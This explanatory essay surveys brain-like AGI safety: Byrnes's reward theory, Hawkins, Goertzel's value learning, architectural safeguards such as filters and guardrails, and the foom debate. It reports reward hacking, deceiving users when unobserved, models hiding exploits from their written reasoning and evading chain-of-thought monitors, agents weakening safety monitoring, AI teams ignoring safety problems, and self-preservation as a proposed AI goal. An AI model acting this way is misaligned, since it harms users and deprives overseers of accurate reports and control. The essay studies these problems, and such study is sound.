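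Songbirds suggest that a brain can compute complicated rewards. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to how closely each note matches the remembered song. The same circuits suppress this response when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on a comparison with a memory and on who is listening, which makes it more plausible that a human brain could reward something as subtle as a friend's good opinion.

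In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes also discusses MuZero, a program that learns to play games by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting its behaviour to get more reward. Byrnes argues that if programmers always set its reward to zero, it would make random moves forever and certainly wouldn't start fighting for justice. This is good evidence that a pure reinforcement learner gets its aims from its reward function, but it doesn't show that every kind of AI does.

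The broad division into a learning part and a rewarding part therefore has decent support, but the details are much less certain. Nobody has confirmed the circuit Byrnes proposes for human compassion, and Asterisk calls his theory "far from validated in its details". Cosmides, Tooby and other psychologists who think the mind has many inborn modules would also deny that the cortex starts from scratch. But their view gives no more reason to expect human values in a machine, because concern for others would still depend on inborn machinery that a designer could leave out.

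### Why he expects a ruthless result

Byrnes suspects that developers would have to include a few human drives. A system that starts with no knowledge probably needs some form of curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language, or it might study something unhelpful, such as patterns in clouds. He sees no need for guilt, loyalty or a sense of fairness. Developers would also be tempted to add drives that no animal has, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance. He expects this to work well until the system is able to break into the bank's computers and change the balance itself.

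Byrnes develops the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He thinks only two explanations work in practice for how an AI could find the right actions to run a company for years. One is imitation, in which the AI does what a skilled person would do. The other is consequentialism, in which it has goals and searches for actions that will achieve them. Brain-like AGI, his term for AGI that uses the brain's main learning principles, would rely on consequentialism.

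A search like this finds whatever works, including methods that the designers would hate. If an AI gets reward when a person is happy, it can get that reward by drugging the person. If it loses reward when people catch it lying, it can stop lying or lie more carefully. AI researchers saw small versions of this throughout the 2010s, when programs regularly exploited loopholes in how their designers scored success.

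The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent can do a task by helping its user or by deceiving him.

| Action | Task reward | Social reward | Total with social reward | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 4 | +3 | 7 | 4 |
| Deceive | 6 | −5 | 1 | 6 |

When the social terms apply, the agent helps, because 7 is more than 1. If they apply only when someone is watching, it deceives the user whenever nobody is, because 6 is more than 4. If the agent thinks someone is watching with probability *p*, helping is worth 4 + 3*p* and deceiving is worth 6 − 5*p*, so it helps only if *p* is above 1/4. An agent that became better at hiding its deception could bring *p* below 1/4 and start deceiving the user without any change in its reward function.

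Byrnes expects ordinary rewards to produce this second kind of agent. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button each time she notices her robot following the rules, he thinks the robot will learn to want to be seen following the rules. Approval Reward is different because it responds to a person's own thoughts as well as to other people's reactions. In the illustration, merely planning to deceive the user would bring the penalty.

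The argument is convincing for a powerful agent that learns almost entirely from a simple reward. Its weak point is the assumption that programmers will fail to find a better reward, since evolution apparently found one for us.

### Designing social drives for a machine

Byrnes is now trying to work out what that better reward would be. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines a research group that has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence, has a ruthless AGI in its laboratory and asks him what code to write. He also assumes that training such a system takes little computing power and that rivals are close behind, so the group needs an answer soon.

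His proposal starts with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He would leave out their counterparts, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights, as well as bloodlust and teenage angst. *The Transmitter*, a neuroscience publication, takes a similar position on brain-inspired AI in general, arguing that researchers needn't copy the whole brain and can concentrate on the features useful for safety.

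Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself. An AI that cared only about making people feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes wants Approval Reward to counteract this by making the AI respect what people want and take pride in being honest and helpful. Very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, and very strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else. He reasons that there should be a useful range in between, though he doesn't know where it is.

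To build these drives, engineers would first have the AI watch a lot of video of people, then search its world model for concepts that correspond to human emotions. Detectors for cues such as speech and faces would keep its attention on people. The AI would receive Sympathy Reward when it noticed that someone was happy, and Approval Reward when people it was talking to were pleased with it. The engineers could choose whose approval it would seek.

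Byrnes points out two ways this could go wrong. First, the AI might care about the wrong things. Human sympathy seems to depend on cues such as faces and voices, and an AI that used similar cues might be as indifferent to people as we are to bacteria, or might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. Second, the AI might learn to seem honest without being honest, because that is easier to learn and wins the same approval.

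To get around the second problem, Byrnes suggests a more indirect route. People who love wine tend to admire others who love it, and may then come to take pride in being connoisseurs. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being truthful. Byrnes thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty himself. He admits that it seems a crazy and convoluted way to make a machine honest, and that he would never have thought of it without the human example. The proposal is a sketch that depends on an unproven theory of the brain, but it does identify what a designer would have to add to a human-like learner.

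### Hawkins's machine without drives

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain into a part that learns and an older part that supplies urges, but he concludes that a machine modelled on the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, would have no drives unless its designers added some. He compares the neocortex to a map, which can help people reach good or bad places but has no goals of its own. His group is building such machines, and *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes the first, a system called Monty.

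Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but nobody plans to build only a cortex. Hawkins himself writes that we wouldn't want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. The robots would need something that rewarded progress on the building, and their behavior would then depend on how the designers defined progress.

Hawkins expects designers to build in safeguards as well, and compares them to automatic braking in a car, which brakes for an obstacle even if the driver is pressing the accelerator. This works in a car because engineers can specify in advance what an obstacle is. Specifying every kind of harm that a general planner might cause would be much harder.

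Hawkins hopes that the human neocortex will overrule the older brain's urges and aim for a better future. But if the neocortex is only a map, it contains no basis for preferring one future to another. Byrnes concludes that our nobler aims must come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, as hunger does. Hawkins is probably right that general learning machinery has no values of its own, but this is little reassurance once people give the machine work.

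### Raising an OpenCog system

Goertzel, who designed OpenCog, emphasizes upbringing more. His paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes the Value Learning Thesis, according to which an AGI will probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it those values through interaction and experience while its intelligence is growing toward the human level. He presents this thesis as more relevant to the future of AGI than Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the two are compatible. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he explains that his argument is about a mind raised with particular values, not just any mind of a given intelligence.

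In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), which IEET also published, he suggests eight goals for programmers to start with:

- joy, for all sentient beings
- growth, meaning the creation of new patterns in the universe
- choice, for all sentient beings
- continuity, which balances growth
- novelty in what the system perceives, does and thinks
- human pleasure and fulfillment
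- human pleasure with the AGI itself
- self-preservation

Goertzel would express most of these goals in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. The goals are starting points, and the system would learn what they mean in practice by doing things with people. It could also revise them, because he worries that a mind unable to change goals written by much simpler minds might develop inner conflicts, as people do over sex and status.

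Goertzel expects the resulting values to be roughly human, but more consistent than ours. People usually care far more about a starving child in front of them than about one on the other side of the world, and more about people who resemble them. He doubts that an OpenCog system would have these tendencies as strongly, because it reasons with explicit probabilities and didn't evolve in a tribe. He concedes that his list is somewhat arbitrary and closely matches his own values. He also describes OpenCog's architecture as fundamentally different from ours, so on his view the similarity in values would come mostly from the starting goals and the teaching.

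Byrnes's theory suggests the objection that upbringing works on children because they are born with machinery that responds to it. Newborns already pay special attention to faces and speech, and approval feels good to children before anyone explains why it matters. A kitten raised in the same house lacks this machinery, so it doesn't acquire the family's sense of fairness.

Goertzel's starting goals could serve some of the same purpose, because they give the system a reason to care whether people are happy. But it is hard to get a powerful learner to pursue what the words mean. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to install a complicated goal stated in natural language as the driving motive of a brain-like AGI. Goertzel anticipates part of the problem, since his system would work toward approximations of its goals, and a poor approximation of novelty could lead it to believe it was experiencing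 novelty when it wasn't. Two of his goals depend on how pleased people appear to be, so a system that learned to produce that appearance would resemble the agent that is honest only when someone is watching.

### Psychopaths

Psychopaths provide the clearest human evidence that values don't come automatically with intelligence. Byrnes, who calls them "sociopaths", has known a couple of highly capable ones, who understood language and science and could carry out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they could, he says, we would call it an AGI without hesitation. These people could also answer questions about justice and honour correctly, but had no desire to act accordingly.

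Herd, the alignment researcher who compared language-model agents with the brain, argues that reproducing human reasoning and learning is not a method of alignment, because it gives a system abilities that designers still have to direct at something good. He suspects that psychopathy is human cognition without the mechanisms that create empathy, although he admits that this is hard to prove.

Attempts to treat psychopaths also count against relying on upbringing alone. The journalist Jon Ronson has described classes that tried to teach them empathy, in which they only got better at faking it.

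These cases don't show how likely a designed mind is to lack concern for others. Most people care about others, and even psychopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. Byrnes suggests that psychopaths have the same basic social circuits as other people, but that some of these circuits are very weak. If so, a small difference in the settings of the reward system can affect values more than a large difference in how a mind reasons.

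### Decency under unequal power

Even an AI with an exact copy of human drives might not behave as decently as people do, because human decency may depend partly on people having roughly equal power. Nearly everyone has to live among others who can punish them or refuse to cooperate with them, but a superintelligence might not.

Byrnes went back and forth on this problem for a long time and presents it as an argument with himself. On the pessimistic side, he notices that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could invent lies so good that it would never imagine getting caught, and in the illustration its *p* would fall below 1/4. Power could also increase the reward for deception. If deceiving the user brought 20 on the task instead of 6, the agent would deceive him even with the social penalty in full force, because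 deception would total 15 and honesty 7.

Byrnes offers some grounds for optimism. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is happy to annoy people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being an honest person than about what others will do to him. People also try to live up to the example of Jesus or a cartoon character, whose opinion they can't manipulate. Byrnes thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of great power in Singapore.

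Byrnes concludes that some human-like motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right setup. One politician is weak evidence, and no ruler has been in a superintelligence's position, because even dictators need other people to carry out their orders and worry about losing power. So we can't learn much from human history about how our drives would work in a mind that depended on nobody.

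### Values learned from text

Language models have no equivalent of a hypothalamus and were not raised in a family, but they learned from text to talk about right and wrong much as people do, and they usually behave helpfully. Byrnes accepts that they act to some extent as though they had Approval Reward, and he thinks this is because they imitate people who do have it. His description of their behavior is based on his own observation, not a measurement, but few people who use these models would dispute it.

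This is important evidence against the idea that human-like conduct requires a human-like structure. It also contradicts Bostrom's 2012 expectation that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values and dispositions. Training language models on text gave them a rough version of human moral conduct.

Good conduct doesn't prove that a model cares about anyone, since a confidence trickster can also behave well. The text that models are trained on contains human faults as well as virtues. The Transmitter gives the example of the chatbot Sydney, whose training data may have included many hostile arguments from social media.

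Byrnes has another reason for not expecting this good behaviour to last, which is that language models imitate in a way that people don't. When a person predicts what someone else will say, she predicts sounds, and saying the words herself requires different commands to her throat and mouth. A language model outputs the word it predicts, so it can take on human conduct directly, without any inborn drive to be like other people. Byrnes thinks that nearly all of the model's ability comes from this kind of imitation, and that this limits what it can do.

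Byrnes illustrates that limit with a thought experiment in which we seal millions of AIs in a box with a virtual world and open it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in that position would have invented new sciences, as our ancestors did without any outside teacher, but Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them would not. They could learn what people already know about a subject, but not the process by which a person comes to understand a new one. He doesn't think writing notes would solve this. If people who had never heard of linear algebra each worked on it for one hour and then handed their notes to the next person, none of them would have time to absorb the concepts well enough to add to them.

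He therefore sees two possibilities. If language models continue to depend on imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and a more consequentialist kind of AI will eventually replace them. If developers get language models to make open-ended discoveries, they will do it by training the models to pursue results, and the models will gradually lose the good conduct they learned from text. In February 2026, he favoured the first possibility. Systems built around language models have since made original discoveries, which makes the second more relevant, although his sealed box is a much harder test than any single discovery.

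One commenter on his essay asked why a model couldn't imitate the way people invent things, including the social instincts that restrain them while they do it. Another, who studies continual learning (AI that keeps learning while in use), argued that developers could continue training a model's character for as long as it was learning. The model could also check what it learned against the values it already had, as people do. Someone working hard toward a goal usually notices if success is starting to conflict with her reasons for wanting it. This commenter thought such methods would more likely than not produce well-behaved AGI, but was less confident about superintelligence.

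Byrnes replies that endless learning needs some objective standard to keep it from going wrong, and that the more the model learns from that standard, the less its original training will matter. Simple arithmetic supports both sides. If the original training counts as one unit and the model later learns from 99 more, the original makes up only 1% of the total. But if a fifth of all the later training concerns character, character training stays close to 20% of the total however long the learning continues. A share of the training isn't the same as a share of the influence on behaviour, but the arithmetic still shows that good conduct doesn't have to fade just because a model keeps learning.

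The commenter's proposal depends on whether trainers can tell good character from a good imitation of it. If they reward whatever looks honest to them, more character training may only teach the model to look honest. Byrnes found the same problem with rewarding a robot for following rules.

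## Safety proposals that rely on the architecture, and how they have fared

If trainers can't reliably tell good character from an imitation of it, they could build some of the safety into other parts of the system, such as a written list of goals, a readable log of its reasoning or a filter that blocks certain actions. Researchers proposed such designs well before language models were very useful. Each design depends on an assumption about how the finished system will behave, and experiments with language-model agents have begun to test some of these assumptions.

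### Explicit goals and a moral education

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could guarantee how a machine far more intelligent than people would behave, so they looked for ways to make friendly behavior more likely.

Goertzel and Pitt started from the human mind, in which, by their account, each kind of memory supports its own kind of moral ability. Episodic memory lets a person compare a dilemma with earlier ones, declarative memory lets her reason from principles, and procedural memory gives her good habits that she may be unable to explain. She also needs attention to notice that a question is a moral one, or she won't use any of these abilities. Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have all of them and to learn ethics in stages, as children do, because a system that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers would gain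 little from being taught about justice.

However, they chose not to copy human motives. They argued that human empathy grows out of experiences of having a human body, such as a baby's physical contact with its parents. A video game character has no such experiences, so nobody can predict how a copy of human motives would work in it. They also pointed out that people often abuse great power when nobody supervises them.

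Their alternative is a short list of explicit top-level goals. The system works out its own subgoals and spends much of its activity on them. Each goal is also linked to many related concepts in memory, which makes the goal harder to remove. For example, a system with the goal of respecting people's choices might also hold hundreds of beliefs about consent, promises and coercion. Those beliefs could keep steering the system toward similar conduct even if someone erased the goal.

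The proposal assumes that the list of goals controls what the system does. Goertzel and Pitt concede that other processes could push the system into acting against those goals. Their experiments at the time did little to settle this. The researchers gave their virtual characters goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, but chose none of them to make the characters friendly. No OpenCog system has since become capable enough to test the idea seriously.

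### Goals and reasoning in plain language

Herd's proposal for language-model agents needs much less new engineering. A user writes the goals in English, including ethical ones such as avoiding harm and accepting correction. The program around the model puts these goals back into the context window often enough that they keep guiding its behaviour. It also prompts the model to check each plan against the goals and to call in a person when a plan might conflict with one. Because the agent plans in English, people can read how it reached a decision.

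Herd thought a model good at predicting human text would already weigh competing goals much as a well-informed person does. He also expected companies to build agents on such models, as they since have, whether or not they cared about safety. He therefore thought this approach would require little extra from them.

He also acknowledged the weaknesses. A capable agent would write far more than anyone could read, and the meaning of its goals could drift as it learned. If one of its goals was never to change its goals, it might also resist correction. Above all, the model might compute something that its text didn't show.

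Several research groups tested this last worry in 2025. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a planted flaw let them earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

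OpenAI's results were more encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to monitor another for two kinds of cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when given the other model's reasoning, but 60% when given only its actions. However, when the researchers penalized the monitored model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

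These findings fit together if a model needs to write out its reasoning for some tasks but not others. A hint can affect its answer without appearing in the text, whereas a complicated plan is hard to carry out without notes. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, supports this. Herd's proposal therefore looks most useful for detecting long, difficult schemes and least useful for detecting quick biases. It also depends on developers not training the reasoning to look good. All three groups tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

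People also give reasons that weren't the real ones, so an agent whose stated reasons are unreliable resembles a person in that respect. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and then said they had chosen them for their quality.

### Human-like steps that engineers can trace

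Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) relies on structural resemblance to human minds more than the other proposals do. Conjecture, an AI safety company that Connor Leahy co-founded, wanted its systems to succeed in the way people do, so that a chess program would win by thinking like a strong human player. Engineers would reproduce the steps of human reasoning rather than copy neurons. They could use neural networks or ordinary code, as long as nothing unexplained happened in the background.

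Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works but nobody understands, which includes most of modern machine learning. Conjecture's engineers would use as little Magic as possible and mark every place where they used it. The programming language Rust takes a similar approach to memory errors. It normally forbids certain dangerous operations, and a programmer who needs one must label that code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

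If engineers understood a system this well, they could keep its abilities within the human range. Conjecture thought this would help because our laws and institutions already work tolerably well for beings with human abilities. Its proposed test was that any organization should work much as before if these systems replaced its people.

Conjecture wanted systems to be safe for the same reasons humans are, but it also expected engineers to be able to leave out most emotions, values and desires. These aims are in tension, since laws work on people partly because people fear prison and care what their neighbours think. Conjecture acknowledged in a footnote that our institutions assume emotional and cultural limits as well as limits on ability. A system with human reasoning and none of those feelings would be more like Byrnes's psychopaths than the average employee.

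Conjecture also assumed that engineers could build something useful this way while competitors used every method available. It admitted that its path to AGI was slower, comparing Deep Blue, a chess program that took a lot of specialized human work, with the much stronger AlphaZero. Conjecture withheld most technical details because it thought other companies were racing toward dangerous systems, and this secrecy made its plan hard to assess. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* thought the plan would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful, because it didn't connect with anyone else's safety work. Another liked the plan for being so different, reasoning that nobody knew how to solve alignment.

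Conjecture later described a more modest version in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, which recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly, as components. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) compare such tasks to instructions that a manager could hand to an intern on a sheet of paper. They argue that in most engineering, people have to understand a system better before they can make it more capable, while AI developers can make their systems more capable just by adding data and computing power.

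In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. Companies fail for many reasons, so this doesn't show that its method was impossible. But the strongest systems of late 2026 came from the approach Conjecture rejected, and nobody has shown that traceable steps can produce comparable ability.

### Fixed objectives and designed-in limits

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would put the safety in the planner. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes an agent with a world model, which predicts where each course of action would lead, and a cost module, which scores the prediction. Part of the cost module is fixed, so learning can't alter it. In later talks LeCun added guardrails, which are penalties for dangerous results. The agent then chooses the actions that minimize:

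(predicted distance from the goal) + (predicted guardrail penalties)

A kitchen robot, for instance, could have a large penalty for moving its arm quickly while holding a knife near a person. The robot would compare possible movements and reject the dangerous ones before moving. A language model that has only learned to prefer safe answers has no separate check like this.

However, the penalty applies only to the future the robot predicts. If its world model doesn't predict that a child will run into the kitchen, the guardrail won't stop the arm. Designers also have to define harm in terms the model can recognize, which is the problem with Hawkins's comparison to automatic braking. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) was a fair test of this kind of planning, but not of guardrails. It moved objects with a robot arm by choosing actions whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal.

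In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), the independent researcher Koen Holtman models his design on companies instead of individual minds. He notes that a law-abiding company has compliance officers who can block a plan however profitable it is, and he proposes the same arrangement for an AI. One component lists the possible actions, a second removes the illegal ones using rules people wrote by hand, and a third picks the most profitable of the rest. An advertising system built this way would never show gambling adverts to children, because it would remove that option before comparing profits.

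Companies already use systems like this, so the method works when the actions are simple to describe, such as showing an advert. An agent that writes and runs thousands of lines of code is much harder to check, because the filter would have to determine what the code does before it could classify running it as legal or illegal.

Holtman also considers a company whose AI has learned which customers will complain to the regulator if mistreated. The table compares his remedies using invented numbers. Withholding a service the company owes a customer saves $10, a complaint leads to a $100 fine, and the three customers differ in how likely they are to complain. Each entry is the system's expected gain from withholding the service.

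| What the system counts | Ann (20% likely to complain) | Bob (2%) | Cal (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit after fines | −$10 | +$8 | +$9.95 |
| Profit, with each fine counted 100 times | −$1,990 | −$190 | +$5 |
| Profit, ignoring fines | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Profit, ignoring fines, with a $15 penalty for each withheld service | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

An ordinary profit maximizer serves Ann and cheats Bob and Cal. Multiplying the fines protects Bob but not Cal, because Cal complains too rarely. A system that ignores fines treats everyone alike, as Holtman intended, but in this example it cheats all three. Only a direct penalty for the mistreatment protects all of them, and Holtman calls that the safer option.

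Holtman's most unusual idea is to make an AI act on a world model that is wrong in a chosen way, as when it ignores the fines. People can do this easily. Children play as if the floor were lava, and we expect a shopkeeper to treat men and women alike even if one group is more profitable. Engineers can make the same kind of change to a model they wrote by hand. In a deep neural network, however, the knowledge that the floor is wood is spread over a vast number of parameters, and in 2021 Holtman called reliable editing of such networks an open problem. His partial workaround was to place the network inside a causal diagram that changes its predictions. If the system then expects to gain nothing by disabling its own safety mechanisms, it has less reason to try.

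OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, so protecting a safeguard from the system it limits is already a practical problem.

### Whether learned symbols stay readable

Holtman favours older AI methods partly because people can inspect them, and Soar and OpenCog share some of that advantage. But people write only the initial symbols in such a system, and if it became generally intelligent, it would have learned most of its content itself.

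Some learned content stays readable. When a Soar delivery robot learns to turn left at a certain junction when it is carrying a parcel for room 12, a programmer can read the new rule because it uses terms that programmers supplied. Learned content is harder to understand when a system creates its own concepts. It might create an item with 900 weighted links to other items, some of which it also created. A programmer could read any one link without knowing what the item stood for.

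Goertzel and Pitt proposed that a community of AGIs should watch one another for bad behaviour. This monitoring would be easiest with a system like Cyc, whose copies all use the same explicit logic, but most AGI researchers doubt that a fully explicit system could become very capable. Each copy of OpenCog would learn new concepts from its own experience, and those concepts might have no short translation into symbols the copies share. Goertzel and Pitt planned a translation mechanism called Psynese but hadn't built it. Human inspectors would need a translator at least as much as the copies would.

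A system can also be too large to understand even when people wrote every symbol in it. Leahy and Alfour retell a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database software, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of interacting settings. By this account, nobody understands all of it, so engineers who change one line have to run millions of tests to find out what they broke. This is only an anecdote, but the software it describes consists entirely of explicit symbols. Such symbols let people check individual steps, which is useful after an accident, but they don't ensure that anyone can predict what the whole system will do.

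### Teams that check less

Many language-model agents now work in teams, with one agent as manager and others as specialists. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well in these teams.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. Within the budget, they could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least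 half the cases.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs per arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from results on another task.

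Srinivasan and colleagues found that much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Social psychologists have studied the same failing in people since the 1960s, when John Darley and Bibb Latané found that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency if they think others are present.

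Most of the obvious remedies didn't reliably help on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work failed, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and so did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better but unevenly. Only a safety lead combined with a written safety specification from the manager reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

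The agents may not have behaved this way for the same reasons as people. Bystanders may worry about looking foolish, whereas developers train models to follow instructions and stay within their assigned tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is usually sensible, because an agent that keeps exceeding its instructions can also cause harm. The similarity is in behaviour, and it came from dividing labour as people do, not from having a human-like mind.

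The finding still counts against Goertzel and Pitt's community of AGIs, which relies on members noticing and correcting one another's mistakes. It also complicates Herd's proposal, because every agent in a team could have good goals written in plain English and still leave the safety of the whole project to someone else.

Agents that serve different people can have a related problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Fishing fleets that share one stock of fish can have the same problem, and better reasoning inside each agent wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

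### Why full alignment may be out of reach

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, thinks no architecture could make a general intelligence completely safe. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Minai considers what a robot would need to work as a waiter or in a nursing home. It would have to act without constant guidance, set its own subgoals, imagine what might happen and keep learning for years. Without these abilities it would be useless, because someone would have to tell it what to do whenever anything unexpected happened. But the same abilities would let it deceive people, disobey them and do harm. Because it would keep learning, it could also lose or reject the values its makers gave it.

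Minai concludes that the best we can hope for is bounded alignment, in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We already accept this from other people and from trained animals.

His argument against guarantees is persuasive, but it is much weaker as evidence of how often things would go wrong. Being able to deceive someone doesn't imply being inclined to, which is why we trust a good nurse even though she could poison her patients.

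Minai thinks the choice of architecture matters. He recommends giving AGI more brain-like machinery and drives, so that people and machines can understand one another, and teaching it values at every stage of training. He compares the usual method, training a model on huge amounts of text and correcting its behaviour afterwards, to civilizing an adult who was raised by wolves. Goertzel and Pitt also want to teach values in stages, but they disagree with him about drives because they expect human-like motives to work unpredictably in a body that isn't human. No experiment has settled this disagreement.

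Neither Holtman nor Goertzel and Pitt would see Minai's argument as a reason to give up. Holtman thinks markets and societies can tolerate some rule-gaming by an AI, so he isn't trying to remove every incentive for it. Goertzel and Pitt expect several imperfect methods to work better together than any one alone.

How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a filter misses 20% of harmful plans, and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning also misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of harmful plans get past both, but if they miss the same plans, 20% do. A filter built from hand-written rules and a monitor built from a language model probably miss different plans, which is a good reason to combine methods from different traditions.

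The harm a single failure can do matters just as much. If a million agents each take 100 actions a day and 99.99% of those actions are acceptable, 10,000 a day will still be unacceptable. People could probably cope if nearly all of those were rude emails or faulty code that someone could fix, but not if even one could start an epidemic.

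## Whether a better architecture would bring a sudden takeoff

People can tolerate safeguards that sometimes fail if they have time to repair them before a much more powerful system arrives. They would not have that time in a sharp local takeoff, or "foom", which would happen within days to months inside a single project. Architecture is central to this worry because one team could discover a better design and keep it secret, whereas any company with enough money can buy faster chips.

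### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs, and Hanson disagreed. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reduced the dispute to the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics.

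If architectural insights are very powerful, a sudden takeoff, or "foom", could begin when one team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it. That AI is better at finding further insights than all the other teams together, so it finds another, rebuilds itself and repeats the process. Eventually it learns so well that it can start out knowing almost nothing and know more than the rest of the world within a few weeks. Hanson didn't count the advantages of running on silicon or having editable code, because every competing team would have those.

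Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful insights remain undiscovered.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| Human mental abilities share a strong common factor, IQ | Other causes could link the abilities, and there is little reason to think clever people have an extra architectural feature |
| People make many specific mistakes in reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and cheaper computing will improve accuracy without any new insight |
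| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Humans could accumulate insights through culture |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Many people can't either, and they have the same architecture as those who can |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, not a new kind of brain |
| AGI researchers concentrate on architecture and share little content | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

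The arguments about IQ and chimpanzees depend on facts about human brains. People's scores on different mental tests may rise and fall together because all the tests use one mechanism. If so, a better version of that mechanism would improve all the tested abilities at once. Hanson suggests other explanations. People with different talents may have children together, so that the talents are inherited together. One ability may make another more useful. Or brains may differ in some chemical resource that every region uses. This last possibility partly supports Yudkowsky, since a machine might have far more of such a resource, but rival teams could add extra resources too.

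Chimpanzees are the better case for Yudkowsky, because they are close relatives of ours and have achieved far less. Hanson thinks culture explains the difference. In his view, culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, and humans had language, free hands and a wide range to roam over. Chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough to catch up, whereas people who came late to farming or industry still gained a lot. Another possible explanation, which doesn't fit either man's argument particularly well, is that a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If size accounts for most of the difference, the comparison is evidence for the importance of scale rather than design. Brain size, language and culture all grew over the same long period of prehistory, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which mattered most.

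Hanson also had five reasons of his own to think powerful architectural insights are rare:

1. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them, and "intelligence" covers nearly every mental task.
2. The arrival of humans, farming and industry didn't immediately let the world support more people. Each increased the rate at which that capacity grew, probably by spreading innovations faster, so any change in human brains must have worked mainly in that way.
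3. Older AI researchers say that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones.
4. Yudkowsky most respected the architecture of a program called Eurisko. Its author, Doug Lenat, concluded from it that the main obstacle was content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn.
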